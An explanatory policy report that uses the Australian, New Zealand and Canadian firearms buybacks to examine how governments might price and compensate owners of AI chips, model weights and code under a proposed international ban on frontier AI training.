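# Government buyback programmes as models for compensating owners of banned AI chips and models

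## What a buyback is, and what a ban on frontier AI would take from owners

In a buyback, a government pays owners to give up an asset, licence or right so that it is no longer used. Despite the name, the government need not have sold it to them. Governments have bought back guns, fishing boats, crop quotas and whole farms, usually because they had just banned an activity, wanted less of it, or were ending the rules that governed it.

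A ban affects people who bought something when it was lawful. The new rule either makes their property illegal to keep or leaves it legal but worthless. The government then has to decide whether to pay the owners, what it is paying for, and how much to pay. A ban on frontier AI (the most capable general AI models of the day, and the work of building stronger ones) would raise the same questions about some very expensive property. The law may oblige a government to pay, as the Takings Clause of the US Constitution does when the state seizes private property for public use, but that question is separate from how to design the payment.

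### What a government can pay for

A taxi driver in a city that abolishes taxis might own a car, hold a licence to carry passengers, and expect to earn fares for another ten years. The car is an object. The licence is a legal right, which may be worth far more than the car if the city issued only a few. The fares are future income, and a payment for them is called loss-of-business compensation.

Some of these values are easier for an outsider to check than others. Used cars have a market price, and so does a licence if holders may sell it. Next year's fares have to be estimated, and the driver, who knows most about them, gains from a high estimate. The values also overlap, because the price of a taxi licence reflects the fares it is expected to bring in. A city that compensated the driver for both would pay for the same income twice. A government could make the same mistake with AI, because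 the price a data centre operator pays for a chip reflects what the chip is expected to earn.

Governments also choose whether to make surrender compulsory. In a compulsory surrender, the government makes it illegal to keep the asset and pays owners who hand it in. For example, a city might outlaw old wood stoves and pay householders for each one they turn in. In a voluntary buyback, keeping the asset stays legal and the government buys only from owners who choose to sell, as when it offers cash for elderly diesel cars but lets owners keep driving them. The choice affects the price, because an owner who can refuse will hold out for at least what the asset is worth to her, while an owner who faces prosecution has much less room to bargain.

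Four past programmes cover most of this range. Australia paid mainly for objects. After a mass shooting in 1996, its governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought them from their owners, who had to surrender them. The United States paid for a legal right in 2004, when Congress abolished the quotas that limited how much tobacco could be sold. Fisheries authorities in several countries have paid for objects, rights or both by buying vessels and licences, usually from fishers who chose to leave. The Netherlands paid chiefly for future income when it closed its mink farms in early 2021, about three years before an existing law would have closed them.

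### The property behind frontier AI

A ban on frontier AI would affect chips, the data centres that house them, the weights of trained models, the code that trains them, the factories that make the chips, and the profits companies expect from all of these. Much of the detail on how a ban might work comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

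An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion FLOP a second at a standard level of precision and draws 700 watts. Because chips differ in speed, policy proposals count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

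A trained model is a set of files containing numbers called model weights. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. The files are as easy to copy as any others. If a developer publishes them, the model is called an open-weight model, and anyone can hold a copy.

Chips, buildings and factories are clearly objects, and expected profits are future income. Model weights and training code are harder to classify. They are more like a legal right, because their value to a company comes largely from being able to keep others from having them, but a company that hands over a file may still have a copy.

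### What the published proposals would prohibit

Two closely related drafts go into the most detail. One is an agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under both, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under international oversight, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Further training of an existing model would have a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP. The main limit is low enough to rule out models that were already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

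Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents that share a site or a fast network would have to be kept in a facility open to international monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and move them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, or some $31,000 each. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold, as would one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

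The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on an unmonitored cluster would be impractical. Very few individuals own that many chips. A lower threshold would cover more owners, and officials would struggle to find them, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to locate. Even so, both drafts leave open a cut to eight, so a compensation budget would have to allow for later claims from owners who were below the threshold when the ban began.

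Neither draft requires governments to take the chips. In its notes on the treaty, If Anyone Builds It would leave large data centres in place and under private ownership, with inspectors confirming that they run only permitted work. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines to a larger site and use them over a network. The notes describe this as no great burden, because cloud-computing customers already work that way. That is reasonable for many firms, but less so for a hospital or laboratory that bought its own machines to keep its data on the premises. Scher and colleagues would generally let sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents convert in place and relocate clusters of fewer than 1,000. They also mention that governments could buy chips from owners who prefer to sell, which would be a voluntary buyback within a compulsory scheme.

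Chip factories would keep operating under supervision and would have to stop making AI chips only where monitoring was not feasible. *If Anyone Builds It* treats a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring and anti-smuggling controls fail. Such a ban would affect a small number of owners in different countries. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. A government that compensated only its own citizens and companies could leave other governments to compensate some of the largest losers.

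A less restrictive design is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and each makes sure it can see what the other is doing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones (the project estimates they could find 98.5 percent), and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. The plan depends heavily on tracking chips but doesn't need the state to own them.

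### Losing the use of a chip

If owners keep their chips, the government may need to compensate them only for the restriction on use, not for the whole chip. The loss is the amount by which that restriction lowers the chip's value. Suppose a hypothetical chip would sell for $30,000 before the ban and $20,000 afterwards, when buyers may use it only to run existing models. The owner has lost $10,000. If the government paid her $30,000 and let her keep the chip, she would be $20,000 better off than without the ban.

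Losses would vary greatly between owners of identical chips. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. A company that built one to train frontier models would lose the main use it paid for. An owner of 24 H100s would need about sixteen months to reach the same limit, so the ban on large training runs would barely affect her. Her loss would mostly be the expense of moving the machines and the inconvenience of not having them on site.

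A chip's price after a ban is also hard to predict. Companies that could no longer train large models would use their chips for inference instead, and the extra supply would lower rental prices. But the agreement would let the leading governments cap yearly production of AI chips, and a cap would make existing chips scarcer. Some owners' chips might conceivably gain value, though owners would have less freedom to sell them. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval before any transfer, with a presumption against sales outside the member countries, and owners would need permission to strip a broken chip for parts.

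All of this assumes that the chips stay switched on. Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, owners would have to power down any hardware whose use inspectors could not adequately verify, which may be most of it at first. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thought in December 2026 that the technical tools were not ready and that a treaty to pause training then would probably mean shutting data centres down until they were (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*). Astral Codex Ten puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. AI chips typically last only a few years. If we assume they work for four years, a two-year shutdown would use up half of that time. The owner would still hold full legal title, and a scheme that paid only for surrendered chips would pay her nothing.

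Model weights raise a similar difficulty. Both drafts would let companies keep running their old models and selling access to them, so the weights would retain some value. The models would become outdated, though, because of the 10²³ limit on further training. But Scher and colleagues write that if an existing model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. So the later a ban comes, the less safe it is to assume that weights will stay lawful to use.

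The two approaches would affect training code differently. The drafts would restrict research into better training methods, and Scher and colleagues' version would allow only approved techniques in supervised training runs above 10²² FLOP. Much of what a leading company knows about building stronger models would therefore have no lawful use. Under Plan A, that knowledge would stay useful but no longer be secret, because the AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public. It expects dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders as a result.

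A company's expected profits would fall under both the drafts and Plan A. Under the drafts it would sell an ageing product, and under Plan A it would sell new ones against many more rivals. To value either loss, officials would have to estimate what the company would have earned from models that nobody has built yet.

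## Publishing a price for banned goods: Australia's firearms buyback of 1996–97

Guns were much easier to price in 1996 than an AI company's future profits would be today. Shops advertised them, magazines carried second-hand listings, and most of the guns Australia had just banned were ordinary models with a going rate. Officials collected those rates and published a price schedule, a list of what the government will pay for each type of asset. Owners then handed in about 640,000 guns. The schedule worked well for common guns, and most of the problems involved property it didn't list.

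### From the ban to the deadline

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. On 10 May, police ministers from the federal government and every state and territory agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. A self-loading, or semi-automatic, gun chambers the next round itself, so the shooter can fire again just by pulling the trigger. Ministers had discussed most of these measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without reaching agreement. In 1996 they banned more types of gun than the federal government had proposed. The ban covered the light .22 rifles that many people kept for shooting rabbits, although farmers and professional shooters could apply to keep some banned types for work.

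*The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), by the Australian National Audit Office, is the fullest account of the buyback. The auditors did their fieldwork between May and September 1997, while owners were still handing guns in. Australian states decide who may own a gun, and the federal government controls imports, so each state passed its own law and ran its own collection. The federal government reimbursed the states for what they paid owners.

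Most states had about four months to prepare. They collected guns from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997, though Victoria started some weeks earlier and Queensland didn't start until January. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which surrounds Canberra, banned the guns within a week of the ministers' meeting and collected about 1,000 of them before there was a price list. The owners waited until August or September to be paid.

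Surrender was compulsory. After the deadline, keeping a banned gun without a permit was a crime, and in New South Wales the maximum sentence was fourteen years, as Reuter and Mouzos note in *Australia: A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns*.

*The main reforms*, by the gun-control campaigner Simon Chapman, describes how Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory argued for a cheaper option called "crimping", which meant altering a gun so that it could fire only two shots before reloading. Owners would keep their guns, and the government would save an estimated A$100 million, though nobody explained where that figure came from. Supporters also expected better compliance. One politician said he would rather have 90 percent of owners modify their guns than 50 percent give them up. But the Department of Defence advised that an owner could reverse the alteration within an hour, and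 the prime minister, John Howard, rejected the idea. A government that planned to disable AI chips and leave them with their owners would also need to know how easily the owners could re-enable them.

### Compiling the price list

A working group wrote the rules on compensation. Its members came from the federal office coordinating the scheme, the government's valuation office, two police services and a firm that imported and sold guns. The prices came from advertisements in every gun magazine then available in Australia, importers' and wholesalers' recommended prices for new guns, and discussions with leading retailers. The first version of the price list covered about 340 new and used weapons but left out many models. State officials told the auditors that the federal government had received suggestions for about 200 more.

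The list used prices from March 1996, before the killings. This was the scheme's reference date, the past date at which a government values assets so that its own announcement can't affect the valuation. After 10 May, a banned gun had almost no lawful buyer in Australia except the government, so its market price might have collapsed or risen to whatever people expected the government to pay.

New South Wales' *Firearms (Compensation) Regulation 1996* (1996) contains the price list that owners there saw. A basic Ruger 10/22, a .22 rifle, was worth A$200 used or A$260 new. A Remington 870 Express, a pump-action shotgun, was worth A$400 or A$589, and one version of the military-style AR-15 A$4,250. Police decided whether a gun counted as new or used. Because each model had only two prices, police did not have to grade every gun's condition, but this favoured owners of worn guns.

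Prices had to be the same in every state. Otherwise, owners could have crossed a border to sell for more, a risk the ministers cited in their resolution on compensation. States also had little incentive to keep prices down, because the federal government was refunding them. In practice, prices were close to uniform. However, nobody had set a procedure for adding models to the list, so some states priced missing guns themselves, and the auditors thought that owners of identical guns might have received different amounts. Victoria deliberately paid more than the list price for two models because its officials thought the price was too low, at a cost of at most about A$12,000.

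A police-approved valuer set the price of any gun that wasn't on the list. Owners of expensive sporting guns had further choices. In New South Wales, if the list price was A$2,500 or more and the gun wasn't a military type, the owner could pay for an independent valuation, but had to accept the result even if it was lower. The rule allowed appeals but discouraged speculative ones. These owners could also leave the gun with a dealer for sale overseas, then surrender it for payment if it hadn't sold by the deadline. Typical payments in the ACT were A$250 to A$350, but one owner received A$50,000 for a shotgun engraved in gold and platinum, according to the Legislative Assembly for the ACT's *1997 Week 11 Hansard* (1997).

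Dealers received their own retail price as of 1 March 1996, because the government wanted banned guns out of the shops before the federal list appeared on 5 August. Police could ask for an invoice, sale docket or insurance valuation as proof. The Audit Office thought this approach was reasonable, but it was also generous, because a retail price includes the profit that the dealer would have made on the sale. A dealer who also claimed for lost business could have been claiming some of that profit twice. The checks on prices were also weak. The New South Wales auditor-general found that nobody independently confirmed whether dealers' prices were reasonable, and some remote dealers in the Northern Territory had never published prices at all.

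Most owners seem to have accepted what they were offered. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia, whose leaders had fought the ban, surveyed its members, and about two-thirds of those who gave an opinion were satisfied with the payment for their guns. Only about 8,000 of the 70,000 members replied, but people with a grievance are usually the most likely to respond, which makes the result more convincing.

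### What the programme cost

Taxpayers paid for the buyback. Four days after the ministers' agreement, Howard (1996), in *Funding of Gun 'Buy Back' Scheme*, announced a one-year increase in the Medicare levy, an income-tax surcharge that helps pay for public health care. The increase, from 1.5 to 1.7 percent, would raise about A$500 million and cost a person on average earnings roughly A$70. Any surplus would go back to taxpayers through the levy. Howard at first expected the states to pay their own running costs, but New South Wales and Queensland objected, and the federal government eventually paid those as well. It also agreed to cover two-thirds of any compensation beyond what the levy raised, which left the states with some reason to control spending.

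The states paid owners about A$304 million for about 640,000 guns, an average of A$475 each. Running the collections cost another A$57 million, or about A$89 a gun. This covered police overtime, mobile collection points in rural areas, storage, destruction, and equipment for the new licensing system. National advertising cost A$4 million, and a training course and a police database together cost about A$2 million. The total was A$367 million. The tax office had expected the levy to raise A$490 million, so the scheme was well within its budget, but dealers' claims for lost business were still to come.

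Later figures differ slightly. Reuter and Mouzos reproduce an August 2001 count of about 660,000 guns. The state payments listed with it add up to about A$325 million, but the printed total is A$359.6 million. They also put payments to dealers at A$50 million, citing the Audit Office, but the Audit Office reported that the cost of lost business was not yet known.

### Payments nobody had planned for

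Some owners brought in weapons that had been illegal for years, including machine guns, mortars, flamethrowers, and rocket and grenade launchers. The Parliament of Australia's *National Firearms Program Implementation Act 1996* (1996), which funded the scheme, did not cover them. It allowed the federal government to refund compensation only for self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. The Australian Capital Territory had noticed the gap in June 1996 and advised federal officials to state in their guidelines that owners would be paid whether or not they had held the gun legally, but the officials did not change the wording.

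When other states asked what to do, the federal coordinating office told them it would refund payments for all prohibited firearms. It hadn't checked the Act, and it didn't tell the senior officials who authorised the money. Those officials learned of the policy in mid-1997, after news reports that the Northern Territory had paid A$460,000 for 22 old aircraft cannon. (Elsewhere the Audit Office gives 23 cannon and about A$440,000.) The territory paid about A$20,000 for each cannon, while Queensland had paid about A$2,500 for the same type. Officials had discussed Queensland's payments at a meeting in March, but nobody from the Northern Territory was there and the auditors could find no minutes. The coordinating office mislaid the fax in which the territory reported its purchase.

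The auditors estimated that the states had spent at least A$7.5 million of federal money, about 2.5 percent of all compensation, on weapons and parts that the Act did not cover. Parliament passed a second Act in October 1997 to allow the refunds.

The states had paid lawfully under their own legislation, and lawyers advised that the federal advances were legal too. But federal officials had promised refunds that the 1996 Act didn't cover. Paying for already-illegal weapons wasn't necessarily bad policy. A machine gun is more dangerous than a rabbit rifle, and Victoria's justice department defended the surrender of 247 illegal weapons, which cost A$882,000, as in the public interest. But the money rewarded people who had ignored earlier bans. Reuter and Mouzos warn that buybacks can work like a guaranteed minimum price, because anyone who expects another one risks less by acquiring a gun.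 South Australia and Western Australia accepted already-illegal weapons but paid nothing for them, offering their owners only an amnesty from prosecution. The Audit Office found no evidence that federal officials had considered doing this nationally. Officials running a chip buyback would face the same choice between paying and offering only an amnesty if people handed in smuggled chips.

Claims for spare parts were another surprise. The guidelines allowed payment for parts and accessories that fitted only banned guns, at an independent valuer's price. Victoria wrote its own price list for popular accessories after the first few days, and parts came to about 5 percent of its payments. The guidelines worked for a person handing in a rifle with a spare magazine, but they also let dealers claim their published March selling price for any quantity of parts. One dealer in Tasmania was paid about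 A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, which he would probably have struggled to sell at full price in any market. Officials then restricted full payment to "commercial quantities" and offered scrap value for the rest. The Attorney-General's Department couldn't tell the auditors how much it had spent on large consignments of parts.

The auditors found that the problems with illegal weapons and bulk parts both arose because nobody had assessed the risks before the launch. The department disputed this but produced no evidence that anyone had done so.

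Officials priced hundreds of guns within three months of the ban but took fourteen months to agree on how to value dealers' lost profits. The ban took away future sales as well as stock, and the government had promised loss-of-business compensation from the start. Its first guidelines, in July 1996, gave only broad principles, which left dealers and state officials unsure how to value a claim. An accounting firm working for Victoria eventually produced a two-tier formula, which the ministers adopted on 16 July 1997, eleven weeks before the end of the scheme. When the scheme closed, dealers had lodged 480 claims and the states had processed hardly any of them. The auditors found no sign that the department had ever estimated what this compensation would cost.

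### Why nobody knows the compliance rate

Before the scheme began, the states' estimates added up to about 1.5 million banned guns. If that was right, the 640,000 guns that owners surrendered were about 43 percent of the total. But state officials admitted that some of the estimates were uncertain. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required owners to register many types of rifle and shotgun, so nobody could count them. In 2012 a senator asked the Australian Crime Commission, a federal agency, what share of the eligible guns the buyback had removed. It replied that no reliable statistics existed because many guns had not been registered. Reuter and Mouzos report estimates from 40 to 80 percent, which imply an original stock of between 800,000 and 1.6 million.

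Registers give a better idea of compliance in some places. The ACT had 3,800 banned guns on its register, and only 144 were still missing when the scheme closed, a compliance rate of 96 percent. But people there handed in 5,380 guns, so at least 1,500 can't have been on the register, and nobody knows how many other unregistered guns their owners kept. In Victoria, owners had registered about 220,000 guns of the banned types. The state collected about 210,000 guns, but a fifth of those were unregistered, so it collected about 168,000 of the registered guns, or 76 percent. Reuter and Mouzos put the figure at about 70 percent. Some of the remaining registered guns may have belonged to farmers who were allowed to keep them.

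The table uses Chapman's figures for October 1997.

| State or territory | Register of rifles and shotguns before 1996 | Guns surrendered | Average payment (A$) | Residents aged 15–74 per gun surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | No | 32,132 | 444 | 10.9 |
| Northern Territory | Yes | 9,472 | 530 | 13.8 |
| Victoria | Yes | 207,220 | 489 | 16.0 |
| Queensland | No | 128,783 | 514 | 18.7 |
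| South Australia | Yes | 52,348 | 498 | 20.7 |
| Western Australia | Yes | 50,804 | 357 | 22.0 |
| New South Wales | No | 154,262 | 457 | 29.2 |
| ACT | Yes | 5,380 | 521 | 41.7 |
| Australia | | 640,401 | 475 | 20.8 |

Tasmania had no register of guns, yet its residents surrendered the most per head. The killings had happened there, and the state's police estimated that owners gave up 90 percent of the banned guns. The lack of a register may therefore not explain the low number in New South Wales, though many people blamed it because owners could assume that police didn't know what they had. Surrenders per head are also a poor measure of compliance. The ACT comes last in the table despite its 96 percent rate, probably because it is almost entirely urban and had few guns to begin with.

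The federal government also paid for telephone surveys. Researchers used the first, in mid-1996, to estimate that at least 467,000 people owned a newly banned gun. The department didn't trust the estimate, because many people were unsure which guns the law covered, and it never set a target for surrenders. In mid-1997 the researchers estimated that about 650,000 people had owned a banned gun at the start and that 27 percent of them still did. This suggests that almost three-quarters of owners had complied a few months before the programme ended. But the estimate depends on people admitting a crime over the telephone, and it counts owners, not guns. The survey also implied that about 500,000 adults had disposed of a gun because of the new laws, although the states had collected only about 450,000 banned ones. Some of those people may have given up guns that were still legal. The Audit Office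 concluded that the lack of a target made the programme's effectiveness hard to assess, and thought that a better-designed survey could have provided one.

Some owners spent their compensation on another gun. Dealers in South Australia and New South Wales said sales of legal rifles were booming, but a representative of the trade in Victoria told reporters that owners were replacing only eight of every 100 guns they handed in. There was no national register to check these claims against. But it was difficult to replace a banned gun with one of the same type, because the federal government had banned imports of the prohibited types and Australia's one gun manufacturer sold almost nothing to private buyers.

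Reuter and Mouzos estimate that the buyback removed about 20 percent of all privately owned guns, legal and illegal. More than half of gun-owning households had at least two guns, so they think the share of households with a gun did not fall much. Leigh and Neill (2010), relying on different survey data, say in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* that the number of gun-owning households almost halved.

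### The dispute over deaths

Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, so researchers disagree about whether deaths fell faster afterwards than they would have anyway, and whether the new laws were the reason.

Reuter and Mouzos expected to find little effect on ordinary crime, because criminals had rarely used the banned types of gun. Those types accounted for about 10 percent of homicides between mid-1992 and mid-1999, excluding Port Arthur. Even a large reduction in such killings would be hard to see in yearly totals that vary by chance. With five years of data, they could neither demonstrate a 10 percent fall in homicide nor rule it out.

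The main aim, though, was to prevent another massacre. Their study records at least one mass killing with a gun (four or more victims) in four of the six years before the year of Port Arthur, and none in the five years after it. In a comment published with the study, Anne Piehl calculated a 13.5 percent chance of five clear years even if nothing had changed. This appears to be a slip, because 13.5 percent is the chance of a mass killing in every one of the five years. If the yearly chance was two in three, the chance of five clear years was about 0.4 percent. But that figure overstates the evidence, because six years are too few to estimate the yearly chance reliably. More cautiously, if four years with mass killings were scattered at random over those eleven, the chance that all four would fall in the first six is about 4.5 percent. This is suggestive but depends on very few events.

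*Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (Chapman and colleagues, 2006) counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the ten and a half years after. Using official death statistics from 1979 to 2003, it also found that firearm homicides and firearm suicides each fell at least twice as fast after the new laws as before. A twenty-year follow-up, summarised in Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths*, found that firearm deaths fell 3 percent a year before the reforms and 5 percent a year after. The change was statistically significant for firearm suicide but not for firearm homicide.

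*A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* (2025) disputes the mass-shooting result. It argues that five of the 13 earlier shootings involved types of gun that the reforms left legal, and that Australia has had four more mass shootings since those studies came out. Older statements that Australia has had no mass shootings since 1996 are certainly out of date. New South Wales scheduled a new buyback for November 2026 in response to a deadly 2025 attack at Bondi Beach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026).

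Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used the trends before 1996 to forecast later deaths and compared the forecasts with actual deaths. Only firearm suicide differed significantly, and they concluded that there was too little evidence of an effect on homicide. Chapman's study, despite its seemingly opposite conclusion, also found the clearest change in firearm suicide. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, tested the same kind of data for abrupt breaks and found little evidence of any effect, even on suicide. Their method suits sudden changes better than gradual ones, so it could have missed an effect that built up as owners gave up their guns over a whole year.

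All of these studies rely on national trends, so anything else that changed in Australia in the late 1990s could distort their results. Leigh and Neill instead tested whether deaths fell more in states where people had surrendered more guns. They found that withdrawing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, about the national average, cut the firearm suicide rate by close to 80 percent, and that other kinds of death didn't rise to compensate. Their estimate for firearm homicide was similar in size but much less precise. Comparing states removes influences that affected the whole country equally, but Australia has only eight states and territories, and those that gave up the most guns may have differed in other ways.

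Later research hasn't settled whether the buyback reduced deaths. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* found that suicide attempts with guns had begun to fall before the buyback. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) reports that suicides by other methods were also falling, by 4.4 percent a year, and finds no additional benefit for firearm suicide. Another study compared Australia with a weighted blend of 28 other countries. According to *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (2022), it found a significant fall in homicide after the buyback but not in suicide, the reverse of the usual finding. Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the research in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia on Suicide*. They judge the strongest evidence to be consistent with fewer firearm suicides, mass shootings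 and killings of women, but note that such deaths were already declining.

A drop in firearm suicide is the best supported of these effects, but researchers cannot attribute it to the payments alone, because Australia introduced licensing, registration and storage rules in every state at about the same time. The economist Jim Leitzel, commenting on Reuter and Mouzos, argues that compensation might be worthwhile even if it prevents no deaths by itself, because it helps build public support for the ban.

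## Measuring compliance: firearms buybacks in New Zealand, Canada and New South Wales

Australia's 1996–97 buyback ended without anyone knowing what share of the banned guns it had collected. New Zealand and Canada later ran buybacks with the same problem. New South Wales opened its own in November 2026 and should be able to estimate the share better, because it has a register of guns.

A compliance rate is the number of banned items that owners brought within the law, divided by the number that existed when the ban began. Officials can count surrendered guns as they arrive, but the original total is much harder to count because it includes guns that owners have not disclosed.

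Suppose owners hand in 60,000 guns. If the country had 75,000 banned guns, the compliance rate is 80 percent and 15,000 are still missing. If it had 240,000, the rate is 25 percent and 180,000 are missing. Police might be able to trace the remaining owners in the first case, but in the second most of the guns have yet to be collected. Because the same number of guns is handed in either way, the compliance rate depends on the estimate of the original stock. A government that wants to claim success therefore has a reason to prefer a low estimate, and opponents of the ban have a reason to prefer a high one.

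The numerator of a compliance rate can also be misleading. Counting only surrendered guns leaves out owners who complied by exporting a gun or paying a gunsmith to disable it, while counting forms that offer to surrender a gun includes owners who still have theirs.

### New Zealand: a price list that kept growing

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within a month. Owners had to surrender them, and police bought them between July and 20 December. New Zealand licensed gun owners but registered only a few types of gun, so police had no list of most of the guns they were trying to collect.

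New Zealand police set a base price for each model and adjusted it for condition. They paid 95 percent of the base price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70 percent for a used one and 25 percent for one in poor condition. The owner of a rifle with a base price of NZ$3,000 would receive NZ$2,850, NZ$2,100 or NZ$750. This system was more precise than the two prices per model that New South Wales paid in 1996, but staff had to grade every gun.

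Police also had to keep adding models to the list. The Council of Licenced Firearm Owners, quoted in Scoop's *More than 350 banned firearms*, said police added 16 in July, with an average base price of NZ$4,600, and 24 in August, averaging NZ$4,800. Models already on the list averaged about NZ$3,000. By then the list covered more than 350 models, 36 kinds of part and nine types of magazine. Police were discovering new models when owners brought them to collection events. Police agreed to top up payments to people who had handed in a gun before its model was listed, but those owners had to apply.

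The council argued that the government had banned guns in haste and underestimated both their number and their value. The additions show that officials hadn't known everything the ban covered. They are weaker evidence about cost, because an average price across models ignores how many guns of each model people own. Expensive models tend to be rare. Police eventually paid about NZ$100 million for about 56,000 guns and a large quantity of parts, or roughly NZ$1,800 a gun.

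Estimates of the number of banned guns in New Zealand before the buyback ran from about 55,000 to 170,000 or more. The lowest estimate must have been wrong, since owners handed in more guns than that. If there were 170,000, they handed in about a third. New Zealand's Auditor-General reviewed the scheme in 2020 and found that police had managed it well, although it cost much more to run than they had expected. The Auditor-General could not determine how effective the scheme had been, because nobody knew how many banned guns were left.

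### Canada: optional payment, compulsory disposal

Canada has taken much longer. In May 2020 the federal government banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, and later orders brought the total to about 2,500. An amnesty protected existing owners from prosecution until the government could set up a buyback. The amnesty was due to end in April 2022, but the government extended it to October 2023, then October 2025, then October 2026. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the original ban, and it heard the case in November. The amnesty will last until 90 days after the court's decision, which the government expects in 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026).

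Canada's buyback opened to businesses first, and between November 2024 and April 2025, 190 of them claimed payment for about 12,000 guns and 14,000 parts. According to a government answer to a parliamentary question, published on openparliament.ca, compensation had reached C$13.04 million by July 2025. A contract for checking, transporting and destroying the businesses' guns was worth another C$9.04 million. In a second phase, which closed in June 2026, businesses claimed payment for about 61,900 more guns.

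In the individual phase, a six-week trial in Nova Scotia in autumn 2025 collected only 25 guns, and officials concluded that owners needed clearer and earlier instructions, according to paNOW's *Ottawa says 25 banned guns were collected and destroyed* (2026). Individuals across the country could then declare their guns from 19 January to 31 March 2026. By the deadline, 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Late paperwork raised the total to about 68,700.

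Owners did not have to take part in the buyback, but they did have to get rid of their guns or disable them. Those who missed the March deadline for compensation could still comply by handing a gun to police without payment, exporting it, or paying to have it permanently deactivated. Owners who did none of these before the amnesty ended, well after the March deadline, would risk prosecution and the loss of their gun licence.

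The money was also limited. Officials had set aside almost C$250 million for about 136,000 guns, an average of some C$1,840 each, according to CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026). Compensation was subject to available funds, and NOTO, an outdoor-tourism association, told its members in *Important Notice for Firearms Owners* that the government would pay mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. Owners who came forward were therefore disclosing a banned gun with no guarantee of payment. The limit probably didn't matter in the end to those who declared, because their guns would cost about C$126 million at the budgeted average, half of what was available, and the government has promised to pay for every declared gun that passes its checks.

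Some police forces and several provinces, including Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario and Newfoundland and Labrador, refused to support Canada's buyback, but Quebec supported it. Federal officials sent mobile units to places without local help. In Steinbach, Manitoba, owners stayed in their cars while handing over their guns in a police car park, and staff expected 95 submissions on the first day, according to Walker (2026), in *Federal ‘assault style’ gun buy-back program makes MB debut*.

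#### Reading the Canadian totals

In June the government announced that owners had "declared, collected, or destroyed" more than 142,000 guns. This total combines the individual declarations with the two business phases, and much of it was stock or property that people had offered but not yet handed over. The individual declarations come to about 51 percent of the January estimate of 136,000 guns. That estimate was for individual owners, so it should not be compared with the combined total.

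Even the 51 percent depends on a doubtful estimate of how many banned guns people owned, because Canada stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012. Wilson (2026) wrote in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, for the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, which opposes the ban, that the government's estimate had risen from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000. If the highest estimate is right, owners declared 44 percent of the banned guns.

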